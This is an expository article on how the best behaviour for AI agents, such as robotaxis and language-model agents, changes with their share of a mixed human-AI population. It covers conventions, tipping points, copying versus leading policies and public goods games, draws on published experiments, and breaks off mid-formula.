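# How the best behaviour for AI agents changes as their share of a population grows

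## Why the best behaviour depends on how many others are AI

An AI agent is a program that acts for a person or a company, for example by driving a car, picking a route, setting a price or answering an offer. How well its actions turn out often depends on what others do, and therefore on how many of those others are AI agents too. If one automated car shares the road with a hundred human drivers, it meets human habits about gaps, merging and who goes first at a junction. A car that follows different rules, however good, gets in everyone's way. If there are instead ninety-nine automated cars and one human driver, the automated cars could keep closer together or settle the order at junctions by radio, and a car that still drove like a human would be the odd one out. The best way to drive may therefore depend on how many of the other cars are automated, even when the road and the passengers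 are the same.

The AI share, α, is the fraction of a population, or of its interactions, that AI agents account for. Traffic researchers call it the penetration rate. A mixed population is one in which humans and AI agents interact with one another.

A national or worldwide figure for α is a poor guide to the share that any one agent meets. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, according to state data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Its cars are concentrated in a few places. Bloomberg's estimates range from more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco to a few dozen in Denver (Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). The share also depends on the kind of interaction. The data firm YipitData estimated that robotaxis took 15% of ride-hailing spending in San Francisco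 and Los Angeles and 16% in Phoenix (Darth Sahara, 2026, *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США*). A human ride-hailing driver in San Francisco therefore competes in a market where α is about 0.15, but meets a far smaller share when waiting at a junction among private cars, buses and lorries.

### How often humans and AI agents meet

Suppose that participants meet in pairs, at random. The first of the pair is an AI agent with probability α and the second is a human with probability 1 − α, which gives α(1 − α) for that order. The opposite order is just as likely, so the fraction of meetings that pair a human with an AI agent is

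2α(1 − α).

The fraction of meetings between a human and an AI agent, 2α(1 − α), peaks at α = ½ because α(1 − α) equals ¼ − (α − ½)². It is 18% at α = 0.1, 50% at α = 0.5, and 18% again at α = 0.9. At α = 0.1, 81% of meetings are between two humans and only 1% are between two AI agents.

At α = 0.1, an AI agent meets a human nine times in ten, while a human meets an AI agent only one time in ten. So the designer of an early agent has to focus almost entirely on how it treats humans, and most humans have little reason to learn how it behaves.

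Real meetings are rarely random. Assortment is the tendency of agents to meet their own kind more often than they would by chance. If a fraction r of meetings is always between agents of the same kind, the mixed fraction falls to 2α(1 − α)(1 − r). Larger groups, however, are more likely to be mixed. Even when α is only 0.1, 88% of randomly drawn groups of twenty cars contain both kinds of driver.

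### Matching, differing and helping

In game theory, a payoff is an outcome that somebody cares about, expressed as a number, such as minutes saved, money earned or injuries avoided. A best response is the action with the highest payoff given what the others do. A population is at a Nash equilibrium when everyone's action is a best response to everyone else's. Nobody can then gain by switching alone, but the equilibrium may still be bad for everyone.

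People need not calculate anything to get there. Suppose that each person now and then compares results with somebody picked at random and, if the other did better, copies that person's action with a probability proportional to the difference. Karl Schlag showed in 1998 that this rule produces the replicator dynamics, the standard equation of evolutionary game theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) explains. For two actions, where x is the fraction of people taking the first and w₁ and w₂ are the average payoffs, the fraction changes at a rate proportional to

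x(1 − x)(w₁ − w₂).

Fontanari (2024), in *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation*, proves the same link for large populations in which players compare their latest payoffs instead of their averages. When x is zero in the equation, its rate of change is also zero, which matters for AI agents because it means imitation can only spread what somebody already does. Imitation can also mislead, since an action may have had a high payoff only because of the mix of people at the time.

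A payoff is frequency-dependent when it changes with the fraction of others who take the action. Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, studied such either-or choices, where everyone's payoff depends only on how many choose each way. In the hockey example, players went without helmets because the others did, though one player thought that if the league required helmets, everyone would wear one and nobody would be upset.

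Three small examples show the different ways such payoffs can change with the AI share. In each, the population is large, the humans keep to their habits, the AI agents all act alike, and one more participant has to decide what to do.

Two drivers who meet at a junction do better if they use the same way of settling who goes first. Each scores 1 point if both use the customary way, 2 if both use a quicker new way, and nothing if they use different ways. Humans use the customary way, and AI agents use the new one.

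When drivers choose between two roads, a driver saves time by taking the one fewer others take. Each road takes 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the fraction of drivers on it, a rule used in an experiment by Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*. Humans split 60:40 between Road A and Road B, and the AI agents all take Road B because fewer humans use it.

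A driver who lets another car merge loses 1 point, and the other driver gains 3. Humans refuse to let other cars merge, while AI agents always let them in.

| Example | Action | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching (points) | Customary way | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| | New way | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Differing (minutes) | Road A | 63.2 | 44.0 | 24.8 |
| | Road B | 56.8 | 76.0 | 95.2 |
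| Helping (points) | Help | −0.7 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| | Refuse | 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

At the junction, as the share of AI agents rises, it becomes better to do what they do, and the new way overtakes the old at a share of one third. On the roads, it becomes better to do something different from them. Road B is quicker until α reaches one sixth and slower from then on. Refusing to help beats helping by a point in every column, so the share doesn't affect the choice, though it greatly affects how well everybody fares. These results depend on what the AI agents do as well as on α. If they used the customary way at the junction, or split 60:40 between the roads like the humans, the figures in those rows would not change with α.

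Language models have produced something close to the road result. Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, had eleven agents play the minority game, in which players repeatedly choose one of two sides and those on the less crowded side win. Some agents ran on a strong model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the rest on a weaker one from the same family. Suppose that each weaker agent leans to one side with probability ½ + ε, and that each strong agent spots the lean and goes the other way with probability q. If the strong agents all keep to that rule, their advantage turns into a loss once their share passes

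f* = 2ε / (2ε + 2q − 1).

With a 60:40 crowd (ε = 0.1) and perfect spotting (q = 1), the threshold is one sixth, as in the two-road example. In the experiment, a lone strong agent had a small and noisy advantage. The advantage was gone when strong agents made up 0.18 or 0.27 of the population, and at 0.55 they did worse than the weak agents. The experiment used only eleven agents and one pair of models, so it is weak evidence for the exact threshold. It is more informative about the cause, because the same reversal appeared in a control where the agents shared a rule that ignored the crowd. Acting alike is therefore enough to cause the loss.

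In the model, strong agents can avoid the loss by tossing a coin for some of their choices, but they must do this more often as their share of the population grows. With the 60:40 crowd, they don't need to toss a coin when their share is below one sixth, but they must do so for just over 80% of choices at a share of one half and about 98% at nine tenths. If they toss at a fixed rate, the reversal still happens, but at a higher share. When Chong and colleagues gave each agent a private random number to use as it liked, the advantage did not return, and few of the choices followed the number.

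### Copies and fleets

The arithmetic so far would also apply to a growing group of people with an unusual habit. AI agents differ from such a group partly because many of them are copies of one model, and copies tend to act alike.

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) defines a game in which two players each pick one of n options and win only if their picks differ. A player who picks at random wins with probability (n − 1)/n whatever the other player picks, which is 80% with five options. Chong and colleagues cite an experiment in which 16 language models each played against a copy of itself. When they were rewarded for picking differently, the copies still picked the same option 27% of the time, compared with 4% for humans.

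Ezaki and colleagues found a similar contrast in how players chose between the two roads. Every player received a daily message naming the road that had been less crowded and warning that many others might switch to it. Of 100 agents built on one GPT model, 98 took the named road in fewer than a tenth of rounds, compared with 11 of 120 people. The other people ranged from those who consistently took the named road to those who consistently avoided it, and on average people took it 51% of the time. Agents from two other model families moved in the same direction as the GPT agents but crowded onto one road less completely, so the strength of the effect depends on the model.

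The evidence from research work is more mixed. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) compared statistical analyses by human teams with those of two coding agents. Exact duplicates were about as common among the humans (32%) as among the agents (26% and 35%). But the humans' largest set of identical analyses contained 3, while the agents' largest sets contained 17 and 18, mostly because an agent kept re-running checks on one favoured specification.

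Copies can also fail together. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) points out that instances of one model may share weights, training infrastructure and computing resources, so one shock can reach many of them at once. As an example of scale, it cites OpenAI's report of some 10,000 agents working simultaneously on one mathematics problem. Copies' mistakes add up instead of partly cancelling out as independent people's mistakes do in a crowd, and their total varies more when the copies' choices are more closely correlated.

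AI agents can behave differently as their number grows, so knowing how one copy of a model behaves is not enough to predict how a group will. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) describes experiments in which copies of a model met in pairs and were rewarded for choosing the same word. According to Quadir, writing for City St George's, University of London, individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but the preference reversed in groups of six or more.

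The other difference is that human drivers each decide for themselves, while a company can change the rule for its whole fleet with one software update. Schelling called a group that can decide for its members in this way a coalition. In the merging example, a single driver always gains by refusing to help. But if a company's cars make up a share α of the traffic, each scores 3α − 1 when they all help and 0 when none do, so helping becomes the better rule once the fleet exceeds one third of the traffic. Schelling used k for the size of the smallest coalition that gains in this way.

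The outcome is harder to predict with two companies of equal size. Schelling showed that a dilemma in which every individual does best to refuse to help can become any of four games when two blocs play it. Depending on the payoffs, each bloc may do best to help whatever the other does, to do the same as the other, to do the opposite, or to refuse whatever the other does.

### Best for whom

In the merging example, the best behaviour for an AI driver depends on whose interests are considered. The user in the car does best if the car refuses to help, whatever the share of AI drivers. The operator does best if its fleet helps, once the fleet makes up more than a third of the traffic. Each act of help brings a loss of 1 and a gain of 3, so helping is best for everyone taken together, even when only one car does it. People who disagree about how AI agents should behave may easily be disagreeing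 about which of these parties counts.

An overall average can hide a gap between humans and AI agents. Ezaki and colleagues also ran 24 mixed groups of 20 seats, all with the warning. With 5 agents, human and agent seats both averaged about 61 minutes. With 10 agents, the humans averaged 57 minutes and the agents 67, and with 15 agents, the averages were 44 and 80. The groups with 10 agents averaged 62 minutes overall, close to the 60 that everybody would get from an even split of the traffic, yet a person who had sent an agent would have spent nearly ten minutes a day longer travelling than a person who had driven. This was a game, so the agents' delays affected no real person, but where agents act for real users, those users would bear the delays.

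### Copying, leading and conditional policies

An AI agent with a copying policy acts as the humans around it do. At the junction, this is the best fixed rule while AI agents are rare. But the imitation equation shows that if humans copy one another and AI agents copy humans, nobody starts using a better convention that isn't already in use.

Under a leading policy, the agent follows a rule thought to be better than the human one before humans have adopted it. A lone leader at the junction scores almost nothing, so somebody has to accept a low score to go first. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (2026) models a leading policy in bargaining, where AI proposers always make a fair offer and AI receivers never accept less. Humans in the model compare their payoffs with those of other players, human or AI, and may copy them. The AI receivers' refusals make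 unfair offers less profitable, which gives human proposers a reason to make fair ones that the AI proposers' example alone would not.

An agent with a conditional policy treats humans and AI agents differently, or matches whatever its partner does. At the junction, an agent that uses the customary way with humans and the new way with AI agents averages 1 + α points, more than either fixed rule while any humans remain. When merging, an agent that helps only other helpers averages 2α points, whereas it would get zero if all the AI agents refused to help. Both results assume that the agent can tell whom it is dealing with. A refuser that passed for a helper would score even higher than an agent that helps only helpers.

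On the roads, an agent has no partner to recognise and can respond only to a total, so it would have to adjust to the AI share itself. People judge that share badly. In the mixed groups of Ezaki and colleagues, participants estimated the AI share at 63%, 67% and 69% on average when the true share was 25%, 50% and 75%. They still moved to the emptier road, which suggests that an agent might be able to rely on the results of its own choices without a good estimate of the share.

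The share at which AI agents should stop copying humans and start setting new norms depends on the situation, so they should not simply switch when they become a majority. In the three examples, the best action changes at one third, at one sixth, and, for a user deciding whether to help, never. Humans and AI agents meet most often when each makes up half the population, but that does not make one half the right point to change behaviour. At the junction, it would be the right point only if the new convention were no better than the old one, and then there would be no reason to switch.

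## Following an existing convention or starting a better one

A convention is a way of acting that each person follows because the others do. Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026), in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, distinguish conventions, which can persist through coordination alone, from norms, which are backed by social regulation or the threat of sanctions. Conventions are partly arbitrary. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, cite survey data from more than 300 Indian villages where landowners and labourers share the harvest. Almost everyone within a village used the same terms for dividing it, but the terms differed between villages with similar soil, rainfall and farm sizes. An AI agent negotiating for a labourer would probably fail if it proposed a neighbouring village's terms, even if both sides would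 be better off with them.

### The share at which a better convention pays

As at the junction, matching on the old convention earns each participant 1 point and a mismatch earns nothing. Let matching on the new, better convention earn b points instead of 2, with b greater than 1. If a fraction y of those whom a participant meets use the new convention, the old one earns 1 − y on average and the new one earns b·y. The new one earns more once

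y > 1/(1 + b).

For b = 2, the threshold is one third. For a convention only 10% better than the old one it is 48%, and for one four times as good it is 20%. The threshold is also lower if the two conventions are partly compatible. If a mismatch still earns m points, with m below 1, the threshold becomes (1 − m)/(1 + b − 2m). For b = 2 and m = ½, that is one quarter instead of one third.

Now suppose that all AI agents use the new convention, all humans use the old one, and everybody meets at random. Humans and AI agents then meet the same mix, so y equals α for both and they have the same threshold. If α is below the threshold, an AI agent would do better to return to the old convention, and if α is above it, a human would do better to adopt the new one. Exactly at the threshold, neither would gain by switching.

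The changeover has a cost even when the new convention is much better. With a fraction y on the new convention, the average score in the population is

b·y² + (1 − y)².

The average payoff is lowest at the threshold, y = 1/(1 + b), and returns to its starting value of 1 only at y = 2/(1 + b). For b = 2, it falls from 1 to two thirds when a third of the population has switched, and is back at 1 when two thirds have. A population that changes slowly therefore does worse than before for much of the transition, because many of its meetings are mismatches.

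### When AI agents mostly meet one another

Assortment separates the two thresholds. With a fraction r of meetings always between participants of the same kind, an AI agent meets other AI agents in r + (1 − r)α of its meetings, while a human meets them in only (1 − r)α. The AI agents gain from the new convention once

r + (1 − r)α > 1/(1 + b),

and the humans gain from it only once

(1 − r)α > 1/(1 + b).

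The table gives the resulting thresholds for a new convention that is twice as good as the old one.

| Meetings kept for own kind (r) | AI agents gain above | Humans gain above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 26% | 37% |
| 0.2 | 17% | 42% |
| 0.4 | any share | 56% |

With r = 0.2, the population uses two conventions whenever α is between 17% and 42%. Nobody gains by switching alone, so the split can last. Making the new convention better lowers both thresholds by the same amount, so the distance between them stays at r/(1 − r) as long as both lie between 0 and 1.

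The split can leave both humans and AI agents worse off. At α = 0.3 and r = 0.2, humans average 0.76 points and AI agents 0.88. Both would have scored 1 if everyone had kept the old convention, and 2 if everyone had moved to the new one. A policy of choosing the convention according to the partner would avoid the problem, but an agent needs training to recognise which kind of partner it has.

A designer can raise r by reserving a lane for automated cars or by admitting only software agents to a marketplace. AI agents can then start a new convention when they make up a smaller share of the population, but humans have less reason to join them.

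### How a small group can overturn a convention

The thresholds so far are for a participant who compares two averages. A company that switches its whole fleet at once instead compares the fleet's scores before and after the switch. If everyone uses the old convention, its agents score 1. If they all switch and the humans don't, they score b·α under random meeting, so the fleet gains immediately only if α exceeds 1/b, which is one half for b = 2 and one quarter for b = 4. Below that share, the fleet gains only if the humans later switch too.

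People sometimes follow a small group that never gives way. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) recruited 194 people online and put them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members were paired at random, and both partners typed a name for the same picture of a face. They earned money if the names matched and lost some if they didn't. Players saw only their own and their partners' choices, and didn't know the group's size. Every group soon agreed on a name. A committed minority of confederates then joined and always used the same alternative name.

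In the groups where confederates made up 21% or less, only 6% of the other players, on average, were using the new name at the end. In the groups where they made up 25% to 31%, most of the other players adopted it, and at 31% all of them did. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate turned failure into success. The paper calls these players confederates, while a later review, *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024), describes them as computer bots. If they were bots, the groups were simple mixed populations of people and bots.

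The two names paid the same, so b was 1 and the formula above gives a threshold of one half. A quarter was enough because people judge from a limited number of meetings, and by chance some people meet the minority unusually often. In Centola and colleagues' model, each person chooses the name that would have earned more in their last 12 meetings. When a quarter of the group always uses the new name and everyone else uses the old one, a person has a 1.4% chance of having met the new name in more than half of those meetings. With a minority of 15%, the chance is below 0.1%. Each person who switches makes others more likely to switch.

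In a rough step-by-step calculation of this chain, where half of those who face a tie choose the new name, the switching dies out if the committed share is below about 24% and spreads to nearly everybody if it is above. This is close to the 24.3% that Centola and colleagues found in simulations of large populations. If the new name had twice the payoff of the old one, the calculated tipping point would be about 10%, far below the one third at which an agent starts to gain by using the new name.

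AI agents with a leading policy are a committed minority, and these figures suggest when leading could be worth the initial loss. Suppose a fleet has a quarter of all interactions and its new convention is twice as good as the old one. While the humans keep the old convention, the fleet's agents score 0.5 instead of 1 and the humans score 0.75 instead of 1. Once the humans have switched, everybody scores 2. The fleet recovers its loss once the new convention has been in general use for half as long as the changeover took. If the humans never switch, both sides go on losing. This calculation assumes the designer is right that the new convention is better, and it leaves out whether AI agents may legitimately set norms for people.

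The 25% figure is a poor basis for a rule for AI agents, because Centola and colleagues expect the critical share to vary between settings. In their model it is lower when people remember fewer than five meetings, and it stays well below half even when they remember more than a hundred. A bias towards the established convention raised it only slightly in the model. But the players in the experiment had used their name for only a few minutes and had no attachment to it, whereas drivers have followed their local habits for years.

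*Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* tests a threshold model in a large laboratory experiment where people's preferences change gradually. According to Shymanski and colleagues, it showed that a population's tipping point can be predicted from its measurable features. Their own simulations suggest there may not always be a threshold. They placed ordinary agents on a grid or a network and let committed agents move around among them. Each ordinary agent adopted the convention it had seen most often among its neighbours. In many configurations, the new convention always took over eventually. The size of the committed minority then affected how long this took, and the committed agents' mobility did the most to speed it up.

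Changing the payoffs can also change a convention. *Awareness in collective decision-making* (2026) describes this as an alternative to committed minorities, which it calls the typical approach in the research literature. Subsidising the new convention raises b for the people who use it and so lowers the share at which they gain, without any agent having to act against its own interest first.

### Conventions among language models

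AI agents also form conventions with one another. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, ran a version of the naming experiment with 24 copies of a language model. In each interaction, two agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. Their prompt set out the scoring (100 points for a match, minus 50 for a mismatch) and listed their last five interactions, but didn't mention that they belonged to a group. The agents still came to agree on a single letter with each of the four models tested, and in groups of up to 200.

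Ashery and colleagues tested whether a committed minority could change an established convention. They started groups in full agreement on one of two names, then added agents that always used the other. The share of committed agents needed to change the group's choice ranged from 2% with one Llama model to 67% with an older one. It also depended on which name the group started with, because groups tended to prefer one of the two even when agents tested alone did not. In one case, the group gave up the less favoured name without any committed agents. These results show no common threshold like the 25% in the human groups.

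The preferred convention also differs between models. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* reports that populations of Qwen and Phi agents choosing between "her" and "his" settled on "her", while GPT and Llama populations settled on "his", even though individual agents of all four models had shown nearly identical tendencies. For any pair of words, the outcome became more predictable as the population grew, until populations that could agree always chose the same word. If AI agents make up 50% of a population, they could therefore consist of two groups of 25% that favour different conventions. A company that changes its model might also unintentionally change the convention its agents prefer.

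Anagnou and Salge use a stricter test for calling such a pattern a norm. Agents must sustain the pattern by affecting something the others act as if they care about, and similar populations must be able to settle on different patterns. Large populations that always choose the same word don't meet the second condition. They also object to research that writes the stakes into the agents' instructions, because it can't show what stakes the models have without those instructions. When an agent chooses between following a convention and starting one, the cause of a convention matters more than whether it counts as a norm. A convention that comes from the model's training may suit the people who have to live with it no better than the one they already have.

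Agents' positions in a network matter as well as their number. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated up to 100,000 agents whose choices followed probabilities taken from four language models. On a network where a few agents had many more contacts than the rest, a randomly placed committed minority needed a median share of 16% to overturn a convention. It needed only 3% if its members held the best-connected positions, and 35% if they held the least-connected ones.

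These three figures are much closer when the share is counted in contacts instead of agents. The best-connected agents, just under 3% of the total, had about 55 contacts each, compared with an average of 8.6, so they accounted for about a sixth of all contacts. The 35% with the fewest contacts, four or five each, also accounted for about a sixth, as did the 16% chosen at random. At least for these medians, the AI share of interactions is a better guide than the AI share of participants. One assistant that talks with thousands of people would count for far more than one person in a group.

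The network's overall shape had less consistent effects. Agreement took up to twelve times as long on the sparsest networks. Passaro and colleagues found that, for most of the models, a convention was easier to overturn on a network than in a population where anyone could meet anyone, but the opposite was often true for one Llama model. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) found that a population sometimes moves to a new convention more easily through an intermediate one than directly.

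Language models may copy the majority when they have no instructions about whether to conform. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, reports on experiments in which 50 agents each held one of two random letters, saw a list of everyone's current letter, and chose again. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus agents always reached complete agreement without being asked to, while the older GPT-3.5 Turbo agents never did. Most models were less inclined to follow the majority in larger groups, but the strongest could still agree in groups of more than a thousand. Such agents would tend to support a human convention while humans are the majority and an AI convention once AI agents are. This is roughly what would happen under the proposal to copy humans first and set norms later, except that nobody would have checked whether the new convention is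 better.

### Conventions in groups of people and AI agents

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) varied the AI share directly in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*. Each group had 24 members, some students from Chinese universities and the rest agents running on Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which handles images as well as text. All saw the same tangram, an abstract figure made of seven flat pieces. In each of 40 rounds, they met in new random pairs and each member described the figure in one English sentence. They then saw their partner's sentence and a score for how similar the two were in meaning. The people earned money according to that score. They knew that a partner might be an AI agent, but not how many agents there were.

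The measure of consensus was the average similarity between the members' descriptions in the final round, adjusted for differences in personal style.

| AI share | People | AI agents | Final consensus | Change from all-human group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 | 0 | 0.695 | – |
| 12.5% | 21 | 3 | 0.751 | +8.0% |
| 33.3% | 16 | 8 | 0.534 | −23.1% |
| 50% | 12 | 12 | 0.594 | −14.5% |
| 75% | 6 | 18 | 0.725 | +4.3% |

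Consensus was slightly stronger with three agents than with none, much weaker with eight or twelve, and strong again with eighteen. But with three agents, the members agreed on descriptions that compared the figure to something familiar, typically using words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while with eighteen they agreed on descriptions that listed its parts, using words such as "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical". The final descriptions' score for using real-world comparisons, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.80 to 0.05.

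Chen and colleagues also measured how far each side had moved towards the other's opening descriptions. With three agents in the group, the agents moved further towards the humans (0.82) than the humans did towards them (0.58), although with so few agents the difference could easily be chance. In the other three mixed groups, the humans moved further. The agents' wording spread before their way of seeing the figure did. When agents made up a third of the group, they already had a disproportionately large influence on its final vocabulary. Their influence on the underlying ideas exceeded their influence on the wording only when they made up half the group, and it was complete at three quarters.

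The agents gained this influence in the game without being told to lead, for two reasons. They were copies of one model, so they described the figure in similar ways from the start, whereas the people's descriptions began far apart. The agents also changed their descriptions less from round to round. People adopted more of their partners' wording in the first 20 rounds and then changed less, so much of their adjustment was towards the agents' descriptions, which had hardly changed.

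Further groups, all with an AI share of one third, tested agents instructed to copy or to persist. Agents prompted to reuse their partner's phrasing did not significantly change consensus, but they had less influence on the ideas relative to the wording. Agents prompted to keep their own descriptions lowered consensus by a further 9.6%, and their relative influence on the ideas more than doubled. The first prompt is close to a copying policy and the second to a leading one. Leading at this share made agreement harder, as expected from the arithmetic. More surprisingly, copying did not restore it. If eight agents each copy a different partner from round to round, they may just pass on the disagreement among the people.

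In another group, eight agents ran on a weaker model from the same family, with 7 billion parameters instead of 32 billion, and consensus rose from 0.534 to 0.725. Chen and colleagues explain that the weaker model could not keep its descriptions consistent, so it had little influence on the people, who converged among themselves. If that is right, replacing a model with a more capable one can disrupt a human convention even if the AI share stays the same.

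After the game, people in the group with eighteen agents agreed less with the final description than people in the group with three. They were also more likely to think that AI had led it, though this difference was not statistically significant. In groups where AI agents made up no more than half the members, people were less willing to adopt a description if they believed an AI agent had written it. At three quarters this reversed, but that group had only six people. Strong consensus is therefore a poor sign that people are content with a convention. They may have adopted it because most of their partners already used it.

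All these comparisons rest on very few groups. The paper's supplement lists 24, 21, 16, 12 and 6 people at the five AI shares, and every group had 24 members, so there was only one group at each share. The three additional tests had 16 people each, so each of them also used one group. The significance tests can compare only individual participants, who had spent 40 rounds influencing one another, and they can't separate the effect of the AI share from chance differences between groups. Chance matters a good deal when groups form conventions, because a description that happens to catch on early can become the convention.

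The weaker consensus at one third has the best support. Three groups had that share with the stronger model, each under a different prompt, and all ended well below the all-human group. The gain with three agents is less certain, because a second all-human group might also have scored 8% higher than the first. The recovery at three quarters and the improvement with the weaker model are also single cases. If neither people nor agents had shifted, mismatches would have been most common at one half. Consensus was lowest at one third instead, but with single groups the difference may not mean much. The experiment also used only one figure and one model family. It gives a reason to expect trouble at intermediate shares, but it doesn't show at which share the trouble starts or ends. Chen and colleagues recommend low AI shares where people should continue to set a group's norms. This is a sensible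 precaution, but it would take many more groups to support it.

*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that mixing people and AI agents itself causes difficulty. In its experiment, two partners took turns describing one of ten tangrams so that the other could pick it out. Each pair was two people, two GPT-5 agents or one of each, and the final data included 109 people. Over 50 turns, human pairs improved from 81% correct to 93%, AI pairs from 56% to 99%, and mixed pairs from 54% to only about 70%.

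Human pairs and AI pairs each did well with their own convention. Human pairs shortened their descriptions from about 20 words to 6 and mostly used comparisons such as "the ice skater". AI pairs kept writing almost 60 words per description, mostly about shapes, but closely repeated each other's wording. In mixed pairs, people often proposed a short name that the agent did not adopt. GPT-5 was more likely to reuse a description that had worked than one that had failed, except when it was describing a figure to a human. The experiment is a version of the matching game with real conventions. It shows the same problem as Chen and colleagues' middle groups, but the result doesn't depend on how one group of 24 happened to develop.

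In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues tried something like a copying policy by prompting GPT-5 to use comparisons, keep its descriptions very short, and shorten them further as the game went on. Its messages became as short as people's, and its partners believed it was human 59% of the time, compared with 12% for the ordinary version. Mixed pairs also became slightly more accurate, but they still made more mistakes and shared less vocabulary than human pairs, though two GPT-5 agents with the same prompt coordinated very well. The agents had copied how people talk without coming to see the figures as their partners did. An AI agent may therefore need to learn what people understand by a convention, and whether its own attempts to follow it have worked, before copying it helps them much.

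## Cooperation and free riding in mixed groups

A better convention can spread once enough drivers use it, but in the merging example, a driver is never better off helping, however many others help. Economists use the public goods game to study the same problem in groups. Each member of a group either contributes 1 to a common pot or withholds it. The organiser multiplies the pot by a factor r, the return, and divides it equally among all members, whether they contributed or not.

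Suppose that a player has k partners, of whom N contribute. The player's payoff is

r(N + 1)/(k + 1) − 1

for contributing and

rN/(k + 1)

for withholding. The difference is r/(k + 1) − 1, which doesn't depend on N. In a group of five with r = 3, a contributed dollar becomes three dollars, of which 60 cents go back to the contributor, who is therefore 40 cents worse off. Yet if all five contribute, each gains $2, and if nobody does, nobody gains anything. This conflict between the player's interest and the group's exists whenever r is between 1 and k + 1.

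AI agents that always contribute make everyone richer, but they give people no reason to contribute, because a person gains the same amount by free riding however many of these agents there are. A growing AI share can change what people do only if the agents respond to people's choices or people copy the agents.

### Three rules for the agents

In *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents* (2024), Hintze and Adami compared three rules in a simulation of 1,024 players in groups of five. Each player had a fixed probability of contributing. Players with higher scores left more descendants, and mutations occasionally introduced new probabilities. AI agents replaced a fraction α of each player's four partners. After 10,000 generations, they looked for the lowest return at which players contributed more than half the time.

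When the agents always contributed, this return stayed at about 5 for every AI share, as expected from the arithmetic. Total contributions rose only because of the agents' own contributions.

Under the second rule, each player controlled how often the agents around it contributed. The players evolved to make these agents contribute, which cost the players nothing, while withholding their own money. The required return again stayed at 5. *AI Agents That Mirror Human Behavior Can Shift Groups Toward Cooperation* (2026), a news account of the study, calls this result worse than the baseline, but the players in the simulation were no less willing to contribute than before.

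Only the third rule changed the players' behaviour. Here the agents did whatever the player at the centre of the group did. This is a conditional policy, because the agent matches a particular partner instead of doing what people generally do. A player who contributes now brings αk agents along, so the pot grows by 1 + αk instead of 1. The player gets back r(1 + αk)/(k + 1), and contributing pays once

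r ≥ (k + 1)/(αk + 1).

For k = 4, the required return falls from 5 without agents to 2.5 at α = 0.25, 1.67 at α = 0.5 and 1.25 at α = 0.75. The simulation results closely matched the formula.

Solving for α gives the threshold share for a given return r. With r = 3, a player does better by contributing once agents make up a sixth of the player's partners in a group of five, or about a third in a group of a hundred. In very large groups the threshold approaches 1/r.

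The formula assumes that agents observe the player perfectly, which Hintze and Adami acknowledge is unrealistic. If agents misread the player one time in ten, the required return at α = 0.25 rises from 2.5 to about 2.8. When the return is too low to persuade players to contribute, matching is also worse for the group than always contributing. With r = 2 and one agent in a group of five, the players withhold, so a matching agent does too. An agent that always contributed would add a dollar, worth two to the group.

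### When an agent has several people to copy

The simulation treats each player in turn as the centre of a group. Only the central player scores, and the agents copy only that player. In a real group of four people and one agent, if two people contribute and two withhold, the agent can't match all four with a single choice.

Suppose instead that a group has h people and m agents, and that each agent copies one of the people at random. On average, m/h agents copy each person, so a person who contributes increases the pot by 1 + m/h, or (h + m)/h. The pot is multiplied by r and split equally among all h + m members, so the contributor gets back r/h. They recover their contribution only if r is at least h, the number of people in the group. The result is the same if each agent contributes the average of what the people contribute.

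| Agents in a group of five | Share of a person's partners | Return needed if agents copy only that person | Return needed if each agent copies a random person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 25% | 2.5 | 4 |
| 2 | 50% | 1.67 | 3 |
| 3 | 75% | 1.25 | 2 |
| 4 | 100% | 1 | 1 |

Matching still helps, but much less while people are the majority. It helps even less if the agents match a larger group. If they match the average behaviour of a whole city, one person's choice hardly affects them, and the required return goes back to nearly 5. An AI agent that acts as people generally do may therefore fit in well without giving anyone a reason to cooperate.

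Hintze and Adami's assumption fits meetings between two drivers better. In the merging example, where a driver who helps loses 1 and the other driver gains 3, a person does better by helping once more than a third of drivers are AIs that help only helpers. These AIs would need a record of past behaviour or some other reliable sign to recognise a helper.

### When people copy the agents

*Discriminatory or Samaritan* (Booker, Miranda and colleagues, 2023) appears to reach the opposite conclusion about agents that always help. The paper models pairs in which the helper loses c and the partner gains b. Its Samaritan agents help everyone, while discriminatory agents help only people who help. When people give little weight to payoffs, Samaritan agents raise human cooperation more than discriminatory agents do.

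In the model, a person now and then looks at somebody else, human or AI, and copies that individual's behaviour with probability

1/(1 + e^(−βd)),

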